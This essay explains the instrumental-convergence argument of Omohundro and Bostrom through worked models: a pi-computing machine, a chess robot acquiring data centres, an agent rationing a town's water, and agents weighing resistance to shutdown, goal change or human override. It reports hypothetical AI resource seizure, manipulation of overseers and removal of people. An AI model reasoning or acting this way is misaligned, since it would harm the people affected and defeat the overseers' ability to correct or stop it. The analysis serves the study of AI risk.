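# Why an agent that maximises one quantity has reasons to take control of resources and restrict others' use of them

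## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that agents with very different aims will tend to share some of the same means, above all staying in operation and gathering resources. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The consequences are starkest for an agent that tries to get as much as possible of one measurable thing. Such an agent has reasons to take control of resources and restrict other people's use of them, almost regardless of what it is trying to maximise. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its present form between 2007 and 2014, and people have disputed it since about the same time.

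### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent ranks outcomes by one quantity, and picks the plan it expects to yield the most of it.
2. With more resources, the agent could get more of that quantity.
3. Other people use some of those resources, or could block the agent's access to them.
4. Nothing else has any weight in the ranking.
5. So the agent has a reason to take control of the resources and to limit what others use.

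*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a machine that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. Suppose it shares an electricity supply with a nearby town, whose engineers could cut the machine off. It could produce 1,000 trillion digits if it left the town alone, or 1,001 trillion if it took over the town's supply. The machine would rank the second plan higher, even though the town's houses would go cold, because it values only the digits.

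The conclusion depends on every premise. If extra electricity could not produce extra digits, or if the town neither used the supply nor threatened it, the machine would have nothing to gain. Premise 4 is the hardest to take seriously because nobody has ever met a person who fits it, and even a miser likes some people more than others.

### The terms

The pi machine is a *maximiser*, meaning it picks the available plan it expects to yield the most of some quantity. No amount is enough, so even with a quadrillion digits stored, it still ranks a quadrillion and one higher. Its *utility function* is the rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. For the pi machine, that number is the count of correct digits.

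The words "on average" are there because plans can go wrong. To find the *expected utility* of a plan, multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome given plan) × U(outcome)

A gamble with an even chance of 300 trillion digits or none has an expected utility of 150 trillion, so the machine prefers it to a safe plan worth 100 trillion.

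A utility function also gives premise 4 a precise form. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a model universe into regions and call an agent indifferent to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Such an agent may still act in the region, but only to get resources for use elsewhere. This differs from everyday speech, where being indifferent to people roughly means leaving them alone.

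An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with a final goal. Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose final goal is to play good chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot acquires the instrumental goals of getting more computing power and getting more money to spend on chess books and tutors.

A *resource* is anything that widens the range of actions open to an agent, such as computing power or money. A resource is *rival* if one user's consumption leaves less for others. Electricity is rival because a kilowatt-hour used by a processor cannot also run the town's hospital, but a published proof is not, because any number of people can read it. An agent that controls a rival resource can practise *exclusion*, which means keeping others from using it at all, or *rationing*, which means limiting how much they can use.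 The pi machine could exclude the town by disconnecting its electricity, or practise rationing by limiting the town to four hours of electricity a day.

### Reasons, and how strong they are

The argument doesn't assume that the machine dislikes anyone or fears death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sums up the case for self-protection by noting that a robot built to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

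Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it because the trouble that follows from not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. In a footnote, Bostrom says that people might be threats to the agent and are certainly physical resources.

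An agent can also have a reason to do something and not do it. In the example of the two plans, if seizing the town's supply carries a one per cent chance that the engineers notice and shut the machine down before it has produced anything, the expected yield of the seizure is 0.99 × 1,001 trillion, or about 991 trillion digits. That is less than the 1,000 trillion from leaving the town alone, so the machine leaves it alone. The machine still has a reason to take the electricity, since more electricity would mean more digits, but the risk outweighs it. It also has a reason to reduce that risk. If a successful seizure would yield 1,020 trillion digits instead, the expected yield is about 1,010 trillion, and the machine takes the town's power. The premises alone do not settle which case a real agent would be in.

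Bostrom also qualifies the claim. He says that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may find that acquiring them isn't worthwhile, and that other agents of similar power complicate its reasons for doing so "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

Later writers have not always kept the hedges. Arepo (2026) complains in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the definition has been so murky in practice that the thesis may never have made a real prediction. The complaint has some merit. Bostrom himself claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and infers in the same sentence that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. That forecast about behaviour needs more support than the claim about usefulness provides. The five numbered lines above stop at "has a reason", which makes them much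 easier to defend.

### Why the argument needs the orthogonality thesis

An obvious objection to premise 4 is that a machine intelligent enough to take over a power grid would not care only about the digits of pi. If that were right, the argument would not apply to any machine worth worrying about, because every machine capable of seizing a power grid would have better goals.

Bostrom's answer is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

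The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any end. To show that an agent can have this skill and still lack good sense, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, and it may be, but the man could still be a superb planner.

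The thesis could also hold if there were objective moral facts that moved anyone who fully understood them to act accordingly. A machine could plan very well and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts fully. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if beliefs alone could motivate action, the thesis would hold as long as some desires were strong enough to override them.

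This seems right, but the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to end up with a pi machine. Bostrom does suspect that such a machine would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. So the thesis shows that premise 4 is not absurd, but not that it is true of any existing machine.

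Some critics accept that an intelligent machine could have an odd final goal but still expect it to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who wrote in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. This objection is about which means best serve a goal, so it doesn't challenge the orthogonality thesis.

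### From Minsky to the Riemann proof

The idea predates its name. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs faster. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook for Minsky's remark. The attribution is somewhat uncertain. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, credits Minsky only as a possible origin, and in its version the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware.

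Minsky's machine fits the numbered premises well. The quantity it maximises is the probability of finding a proof. More computers raise that probability, and the Earth's matter could be made into computers. The people living on Earth are not a factor in the ranking.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) generalised the argument to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro argued that such systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for careful engineering to prevent them. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said that even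 a chess robot could do harm. If carelessly designed, it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, would break into other machines to copy itself, and would steal resources.

Bostrom then separated the claim about possible goals from the claim about shared means, and gave both the names they still have. His 2012 paper discusses five things that almost any agent would find useful: its own survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He also warned that a machine might appear to cooperate only while cooperation served its goal. A machine built to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best route to more digits, and stop as soon as it expected more digits from destroying the human species. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. By then its standard illustration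 was the paperclip maximiser, a system built to make paperclips that ends up turning as much matter as it can into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares followed with a mathematical model.

Minsky's problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, now has a solution. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 and had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

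Claude and Levent Alpöge's collaboration on the Riemann hypothesis did not destroy the Earth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which says that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" its human partner near the finish. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of a model that Anthropic had not released.

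People who worry about AI drew opposite conclusions from the news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for more than two decades, compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, because the same methods might soon make AI better at building AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thought it lucky that superhuman research had arrived before AI systems could act with broad autonomy in the world. Both were discussing the speed and order of AI progress, while Minsky was making a different point.

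Minsky's speculation concerned a machine that ranks everything by one quantity and is free to act on that ranking without limit. Nobody has shown that Claude, working from a mathematician's prompts, was such a machine, so a proof reached without any seizure of resources neither refutes nor confirms the argument. People could have seen how an unlimited maximiser behaves only if one had been working on the problem.

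## Why would a maximiser want more resources than its task seems to need?

Omohundro uses the example of a chess robot because chess is easy to understand and looks harmless. The robot ends up with reasons to want computers, money and eventually a spaceship, even though a phone can run a chess program that beats any human player.

### From winning games to robbing banks

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, so beating beginners doesn't raise its score.

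Chess programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and a faster computer can search further in the time allowed. With more processors, a chess robot that wins 90 per cent of its games might win 95 per cent, and it could also play more games at once. The robot therefore has a reason to want more computing power and the money to buy it. Omohundro argues that if your goal is good chess and more resources would improve your chess, you should try to get more resources.

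The robot could do harm in getting these resources. Its goal would motivate it to break into computers and rob banks, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, and when other people own the resources, its options include trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Most people would rule out some of these on moral grounds, probably everything except trade. The robot's utility function counts only wins, so it can compare the options only by how many wins it would gain or lose from each. If breaking into a data centre took a day of programming, and earning the money to pay for one took a month of teaching beginners, the robot would break in unless doing so would probably get it unplugged.

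Robbery is therefore not one of the shared means that the argument predicts. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, doesn't count a way of getting paperclips as convergent if another way would yield more of them. By that test, the chess example shows that the robot has a reason to seek computing power, but whether it robs anyone depends on whether an alternative, such as teaching beginners, would work better. Omohundro's examples tend not to separate these two claims.

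The robot also has reason to acquire a processor early, because it can then use it for longer and others can't get it first. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, concluded that a chess machine would want to build a spaceship because most of the universe's matter and energy is not on Earth. He added that this holds especially if the machine's time horizon is very long. A robot that cares only about this year's games has no use for a spaceship that takes twenty years to bring anything back.

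The reasoning in the chess example applies to almost any goal. Omohundro pointed out that every computation and every physical task uses some combination of space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He described rational agents as devices for converting resources into expected utility. An agent that wanted world peace would use the same four resources to pursue it. An agent whose only goal is to turn itself off, for example, is an exception, but Omohundro considers such goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

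### What one more unit is worth

The robot can also win more games by making better use of what it already has. Omohundro called this the efficiency drive. Developing a better search algorithm takes some effort once, but the algorithm then helps in every later game, so the robot has a reason to look for improvements early.

Omohundro's resource balance principle is that a rational agent divides a resource among its parts so that one more unit would do equal good in each. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived it from a small problem in computing. A program can often run faster if it uses more space. At the extreme, it can store every answer in a table and look answers up instead of working them out, as chess programs already do for endgames with few pieces left. More space never hurts, since the program can leave it empty, but each extra unit usually helps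 less than the one before.

Now suppose two programs share a fixed amount of space S, and the aim is to make their total running time as short as possible. If the first program gets an amount s, the second gets the rest, and the total running time is

T(s) = T₁(s) + T₂(S − s)

At the best division, the derivative of this total with respect to s is zero, which gives

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

When space is divided between the two programs to minimise their total running time, one more unit of space would speed up either program by the same amount. If it would speed up the first program more, moving a unit from the second to the first would shorten the total time.

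The chess robot can divide its memory in the same way. Suppose it has 100 gigabytes to share between a library of openings and a table of endgames. With another gigabyte for the endgame table, it would win five more games a year, and with one less for the openings library, it would win only three fewer. Moving a gigabyte from the library to the table therefore gains it two games a year. It keeps moving memory until the gain and the loss are equal, say at four games each.

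Omohundro applied the principle widely, to bodies, minds and planning itself. A body should divide its space between heart and lungs so that enlarging either would help equally. A mind should keep a detailed memory of how to escape a tiger, compress memories that matter less, and forget experiences that will never be relevant again. Omohundro also observed that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further planning, so a rational agent stops planning then instead of thinking forever about how to think.

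At this balance, a 101st gigabyte would win the robot about four more games a year, wherever the robot used it. Economists call this figure a shadow price, meaning the most that an agent would give up for one more unit of something scarce. The robot has a reason to acquire the gigabyte whenever it would give up fewer than four wins to get it. This calculation doesn't depend on how much memory the task "needs", so even a robot that already plays better than any human would be better off with the extra gigabyte.

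Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily make the robot want less, either. If a new compression method doubles the number of positions that fit in a gigabyte, the next gigabyte might win the robot more games than it would have before, or fewer if the only positions left to store rarely come up.

Omohundro thought that the pursuit of efficiency would turn other kinds of system into maximisers too. His example is someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. That person could keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel, without ever being satisfied. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such loops in its preferences, and Omohundro argued that a system with no vulnerabilities of this sort must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

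Bostrom is more cautious about a related case, in which an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could offer that agent a series of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of fixing them. This seems right, and it fits Omohundro's own principle quite well. Removing a flaw is worthwhile only when it does more good than spending the same effort on something else, which isn't true of every flaw.

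### What Omohundro meant by a drive

Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it. So the chess robot will act on its reason to get more computers unless someone counteracts that reason.

In the Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro said that an agent doesn't have to follow a drive, but ignoring one loses it utility, so it will follow the drive unless it is explicitly rewarded for doing otherwise. Suppose a stolen computer would win the robot 300 more games, and its designers subtract 1,000 from its utility for every computer it steals. The robot won't steal the computer, but because the computer would still help it win those games, it has a reason to get it in any way the penalty doesn't cover, such as paying somebody else to steal it.

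Omohundro expected designers to run into this problem repeatedly. If designers gave a machine a revulsion to altering its own code, it might build a second machine to run the altered code. He thought it was hopeless to try to block every route like this, and preferred to give machines human values from the start, including respect for other people's property. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) added that military and economic pressures were driving rapid development of autonomous systems. Designers in a hurry are more likely to leave the default in place.

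Bostrom objects that the word "drive" suggests an urge which willpower might hold back. That is a fair objection to the word, but it has less force against the definition, which mentions no urges and is about trade-offs. Still, Omohundro invited the misreading when he told one audience that an AI would "feel a tremendous pressure" to improve itself.

Unlike hunger, which fades after a meal and comes back later whether or not eating would serve any further purpose, an instrumental reason to get something lasts exactly as long as that thing is useful. A robot with a million processors therefore still has a reason to get another if doing so would increase the number of games it wins overall. It has no craving that might lead it to take a processor that wouldn't help it win.

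### Bostrom on having more than enough

Bostrom counts something as a convergent instrumental value if its "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different goals and circumstances. Resources are one of his five examples. He first notes that people usually want far more than they need to stay alive, and that they use much of the excess to gain status, friends, mates and influence.

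A superintelligent machine with no rivals would have nobody to impress. Bostrom thinks it is entirely unwarranted to infer that the machine might therefore be content with enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. That would only follow if the usefulness of resources were fixed.

A resource's usefulness depends on what its owner can make from it. A lump of rock is of little use to a chess player today, but an agent with mature technology, close to the limits of what physics allows, could make almost anything from it. Such an agent could turn matter and energy into computers to run its mind faster or for longer, make backup copies of itself, or build defences around whatever it values. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

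Mature technology would also make resources easier to get. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent would have to build and launch only one probe, and over time the copies could reach a large part of the observable universe, assuming that nobody already lives there. Because expansion would take the agent so little effort, it could be worthwhile even if the additional resources weren't very valuable.

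Even an agent that cares about only one small place can have a reason to gather resources from far beyond it. A machine whose sole final goal is to have the best possible roses in one walled garden would see no value in anything outside the wall. But it could use material from outside to build computers that work out better ways to use the soil and light inside, or to build defences against frost, burglars and asteroids. Bostrom describes the general version of this case, in which an agent values only a small volume of space, such as its home planet. He also suggests in a footnote that even a machine asked for just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check its work.

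After the first few million computers, another one would improve the roses by too little for a gardener to detect. Bostrom accepts that the returns may fall steeply, but argues that the effort needed to acquire each extra computer may fall too, so a maximiser could still have reason to acquire more.

### Falling returns and falling costs

Suppose the chess robot can build data centres one after another, and each wins it half as many extra games as the one before. The robot also gives up some games while building each one. The table compares a robot that gives up the same number of games for every data centre with one that gives up half as many each time.

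| Data centre | Extra games won | Fixed cost | Net gain at fixed cost | Halving cost | Net gain at halving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,600 | 300 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 2nd | 800 | 300 | 500 | 600 | 200 |
| 3rd | 400 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 4th | 200 | 300 | −100 | 150 | 50 |
| 5th | 100 | 300 | −200 | 75 | 25 |

At the fixed cost, the robot stops after three data centres because the fourth would lose it 100 games. At the halving cost, every additional data centre is worth building. Returns fall by the same amounts in both cases, so the robot stops only when the cost of each data centre doesn't fall along with the returns.

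The robot that never stops building data centres gains less than the one that stops at three. It gains 775 games from its first five and would never gain more than 800 in total, however many it built, while the robot that stops at three gains 1,900. So an agent may go on acquiring resources indefinitely for a small total benefit, and anyone else who wanted to use the land would still lose it.

The robot will keep building data centres only if the number of games it gives up for each one falls quickly enough. If that number started at 1,200 and fell by only a quarter each time, the robot would give up 900 games for the second data centre and win 800, so it would stop after one. A small loss that never shrinks would also stop it. Suppose every data centre in the halving case lost the robot another ten games, perhaps to account for the risk that somebody notices. The sixth would still be worth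 building, with a gain of 12.5 games before subtracting those ten, but the seventh would gain only 6.25, so the robot wouldn't build it.

Bostrom says that the process "might well continue indefinitely" because the cost of acquiring resources would keep declining. The table shows that costs must also stay below returns, however small the returns become, so they can't level off at some minimum. Self-copying probes might come close to meeting that condition, but an agent that has to buy each new machine probably wouldn't.

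### Whether an impatient agent would stop

Another possible limit is impatience. Many models of decision-making assume that an agent discounts the future, so that a resource counts for less the later it arrives. Suppose its value shrinks by a constant percentage every year. Because nothing travels faster than light, an expanding agent's resources can grow only about as fast as a power of the time elapsed. The exponential decline in value eventually exceeds any growth of that kind, so there seems to be a date after which expansion isn't worth the effort.

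Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks future costs as well. Say that a probe launched t years from now will cost c and bring back resources worth v after a further L years. If each year multiplies values by a discount factor δ, which is less than one, the probe's value today is

δᵗ × (δᴸ × v − c)

The launch date t appears only in the factor outside the brackets. A later date makes the whole expression smaller, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. If the probe is worth sending now, an identical probe will be worth sending in 100 million years.

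Bostrom covers the delay L with the phrase "modulo a constant factor", but the constant can be large. Suppose a probe uses 2 units of resources and brings back 5. With a discount of one per cent a year, it is worth sending only if the 5 units arrive within about 91 years. A journey between stars could easily take longer, which would rule out the whole project. So discounting may give an impatient agent a good reason never to start, even though it gives a patient agent no reason to stop once it has begun.

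### Agents that would not bother

Bostrom restricts the argument for acquiring unlimited resources to a machine with mature technology and no serious opposition. His exception for agents that can't easily gather resources also covers agents that can't turn raw matter into anything useful.

Better technology would reduce the effort and resources required, but its benefits must also outweigh what it takes to acquire and use it. An agent has to develop or buy it, learn to use it, and integrate it with the technology it already has. Bostrom suggests that even a machine that ruled the world might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it, was too impatient to invest, or worried that the technology would help rebels if its government became unstable.

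An agent also has to weigh the benefits of more intelligence against the resources it requires. If the agent can consult reliable experts, it may have little use for more knowledge of its own, which takes resources to store and process. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need for a brain, so it digests part of it.

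These limits matter a good deal for any machine that people could build soon, because nobody has a self-copying probe. To get more computing power, a machine has to buy chips and electricity or take them from someone, and a large enough buyer pushes prices up. Its costs would then rise while its returns fell, so it would stop sooner than the robot in the table, whose costs were fixed, though that robot still built three data centres to do a job that a phone can do.

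## Why would it restrict what other people use?

A maximiser has a reason to restrict what other people use if their use leaves less for it, or if they could use the resources to switch it off, change its goal or take back what it has acquired. Without such a reason, it could want more of a resource and not mind what others do with the rest. People may also be useful to it, which gives it a reason to supply them with resources, but only as far as their help is worth what they consume.

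One town could give an agent all of these reasons at once, and they lead to different restrictions. If the townspeople drink the agent's water and do nothing for it, the agent gains by cutting them off. If they work for it, it gains by giving them some water. If they can turn off its power, it has a reason to keep them away from the switch, however little they drink.

### Drawing on the same supply

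A litre of water that a household drinks can't irrigate a field, so an agent that wants irrigation has a reason to restrict drinking. It would have no such reason if one person's use left just as much for others, or if the resource were so plentiful that nobody's use made a difference, as with a river that carries more water than all the fields in the valley could absorb.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro argues that a system that quickly acquires resources gains "a first mover advantage in preventing others from using them". Denying a resource to others can be worthwhile even while the agent has no use for it. Suppose the chess robot expects to need a site for a data centre in ten years. It can wait if nobody else wants the site, but if a rival would build a factory there next year, the robot has a reason to claim the site now and leave it empty.

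Omohundro applies the same reasoning to space, where a system would try to be the first to explore any region. Bostrom writes that an agent that starts late in such a race may find that its competitors have already secured everything within reach.

Bostrom's remark that people are certainly physical resources applies even to someone who consumes nothing. A human body contains matter and energy that an agent with good enough technology could use for something else, though the amounts are tiny. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable would be a bigger sacrifice because it would slow the AI's development, and Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

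A maximiser with nothing to lose would still take the extra trillionth. But almost any risk, or almost any use it had for living people, would outweigh a gain that small. The month's delay could matter more, since an agent racing a rival for the same territory might lose a large share of it by arriving late.

### How much water to give a town

Here is an invented example. An agent controls 100 units of water a year and wants as much wheat as possible. It can put the water on its fields or send it to a nearby town, which needs 40 units and supplies the farm's labour. If the town gets t units, the harvest is

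W(t) = (100 − t)^0.75 × t^0.25

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function and often use it to describe production from two inputs. The exponents measure how strongly the harvest responds to each input. One per cent more water on the fields raises the harvest by about 0.75 per cent. One per cent more water for the town raises it by about 0.25 per cent, because people with more water do more work.

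If the agent gives the town the 40 units it needs, the harvest is about 54.2 units of wheat. Cutting the town's ration to 25 units raises the harvest by 5 per cent, to about 57.0, and no other ration gives a larger harvest.

There is a simple rule behind the number 25. Write a for labour's exponent, so that the exponent for water on the fields is 1 − a. The harvest is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm is easier to work with:

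ln W = (1 − a) ln(100 − t) + a ln t

At the best ration, a small change in t makes no difference to this total, so its derivative is zero:

a / t = (1 − a) / (100 − t)

Multiplying out gives 100a − at = t − at, and therefore

t = 100a

So the best ration is 100 times labour's exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, it is 25 units.

This is Omohundro's resource balance principle again, applied to the town instead of one of the agent's own parts. When the town gets 40 units of water, one more unit would add about 0.68 units of wheat on the fields but only 0.34 in the town, so the agent moves water from the town to the fields. It stops when the town gets 25 units, because one more unit would then add about 0.57 units of wheat in either place.

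If the agent buys machines that replace most of the labour, the exponents become 0.95 and 0.05, and the best ration falls to 5 units. Cutting the town's ration from 40 units to 5 then raises the harvest from about 58.8 to about 82.0, an increase of 39 per cent. The table adds a farm that depends more heavily on labour and one that uses none.

| Labour's exponent | Best ration | Wheat if the town gets 40 | Wheat at the best ration | Gain |
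|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 58.8 | 82.0 | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 67% |

The agent rations the town's water as long as the townspeople's labour adds to the harvest, and cuts the town off completely once it adds nothing. Only the amount their labour adds changes from row to row. The agent's goal stays the same, and it never comes to like or dislike the townspeople.

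The calculation doesn't include the town's need for 40 units, so the rations would be the same if the town needed 10 units or 90. The town gets 50 units on the farm that depends most on labour, and 5 on the farm with the most capable machines that still need some help.

The town's need for water could affect the agent's decision indirectly. If everyone in the town stopped working when it received less than 40 units, a smaller ration would leave the agent with no labour. On the farm with an exponent of 0.25, the agent would therefore give the town exactly 40. But it would do so to produce wheat, and it would stop as soon as machines could do all the work. It would also have no reason to divide the water evenly. People too young or too ill to work would get water only if the workers insisted on it or shared their own.

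Something similar happened to horses when cars and tractors took over their work. People kept far fewer of them, and many of those that remain are kept because somebody enjoys having them. The agent in the example wouldn't keep a town nearby for enjoyment, because under premise 4 it gives weight only to wheat.

The agent may gain little from restricting people compared with what they lose. On the farm with an exponent of 0.25, the agent takes 15 of the town's 40 units of water and gets 2.8 more units of wheat. If metering the pipes and guarding the reservoir took effort worth more than 2.8 units of wheat, the agent would do better to let the town keep its water. With better machines, it could gain over 23 units, so restricting the town could be worth much more effort.

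The formula is much simpler than a real farm. People might also be useful as customers, mechanics or a source of ideas, and each use would raise the best ration. But the agent would still supply the town according to what it got back.

### People who could interfere

People can reduce the harvest without drinking any water. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and if it believes one roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop that roboticist permanently. It would also resist an attempt to make it play both chess and checkers, because it would then play less chess.

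Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one computer fails, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. If someone changed the goal in every copy, all of them would keep running but none would pursue the original goal.

Omohundro suggests two exceptions: a very poor system might accept payment to change its goal so that it promotes a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept a new goal that preserves part of the old one, since the alternative is destruction. Each system gives up part of its original goal because it expects to lose more by refusing.

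People could also take back resources that the agent controls, or build a second machine with a different goal. To prevent this, the agent might restrict even things that don't run out when more people use them, such as a password or the plans for a faster computer, because they could help someone to interfere. It might also place the tightest restrictions on a person who consumes almost nothing, if that person knows how to turn it off.

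In 2022, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied a related effect in a simulated maze of 31 squares. Two agents with unrelated goals shared the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learned first and then stuck to what it had learned, while the AI agent adapted to it. Harris calculated how well each agent could expect to do from every pair of positions, averaged over many possible goals.

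When the agents couldn't occupy the same square and planned far ahead, the AI agent's best positions were those from which it could shut the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This option appeared fairly abruptly as Harris lengthened the planning horizon. Short-sighted agents did better by staying away from each other, and their interests conflicted less than when they could pass through one another.

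The AI agent's rewards depended on where both agents stood, so any step the human agent took could change them. An agent stuck in a corridor can take fewer steps, which probably explains why blocking was valuable. The AI agent wasn't protecting a supply, because nothing in the maze runs out. The result is limited because interference was part of the maze from the start and the human agent couldn't adapt to being blocked. Harris also describes the findings as resting on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

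In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that an agent has a reason to stay in operation only if it expects a better result from continuing than from stopping, after counting the costs of both. An agent that has finished its task, or that another system could replace, may lose nothing by stopping. Even an agent with a reason to continue won't resist a shutdown unless an action that would affect the shutdown is available and the agent has learned to take it.

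### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint, argues that people's power to override an agent is a cost for almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Suppose the agent would expect to get an amount X if nobody ever intervened. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention loses the agent L on average, it can expect

X − vL

The formula is the same whether the quantity is bushels of wheat or digits of pi. As long as L is positive and everything else stays the same, the agent can expect more of that quantity when intervention is less likely.

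On the farm with an exponent of 0.25, X is 57 units of wheat. If there is a one in ten chance that the town will take back the reservoir, and the agent would then lose 40 units, the expected loss is 4 units. The agent would gain 2 units by halving that chance, nearly as much as it gained by rationing the water.

These two ways of gaining wheat can conflict. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that acquiring resources may provoke responses that make those resources less valuable, and a town that has lost a third of its water may well be angrier. Cutting the ration from 40 units to 25 adds 2.8 units to the harvest, but if it also raises the chance of losing the reservoir by more than about seven percentage points, the agent loses more than it gains. People's power to interfere can therefore give the agent a reason not to restrict them, as well as a reason to do so.

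Clark lists four things that an agent could do about a possible override. It could accept the cost, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less likely to intervene, or remove their power to do so. Compared with accepting the cost, the expected gain from any of the others is

R = qΔ − c − p(D − vL)

Here q is the probability that the attempt succeeds, Δ is what the agent saves if it does, and c is what the agent uses up by trying. The last term accounts for the risk that the attempt provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened, where p is the probability of this and D is the resulting loss.

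Suppose the agent runs a campaign to persuade the town that the reservoir is safe in its hands. The campaign costs 0.3 units of wheat, and has an even chance of saving 2. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the town sees through it and takes the reservoir, at a loss of 40, the campaign is a mistake:

0.5 × 2 − 0.3 − 0.05 × (40 − 4) = −1.1

If the chance of discovery is only 1 per cent, the agent gains about 0.3, so a small change in that chance determines whether the agent has any reason to act.

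If the agent removed people altogether, it would also lose whatever they supply. Clark subtracts this loss from the saving, so Δ for removal is vL − S, where S is the value of what people supply. On the farm, the agent would save an expected 4 units of wheat but lose the whole harvest of 57, since nobody would be left to work. Even if removing the town required no resources and were certain to succeed, the agent would do better to keep the town. But as machines take over the work, both S and the town's ration shrink.

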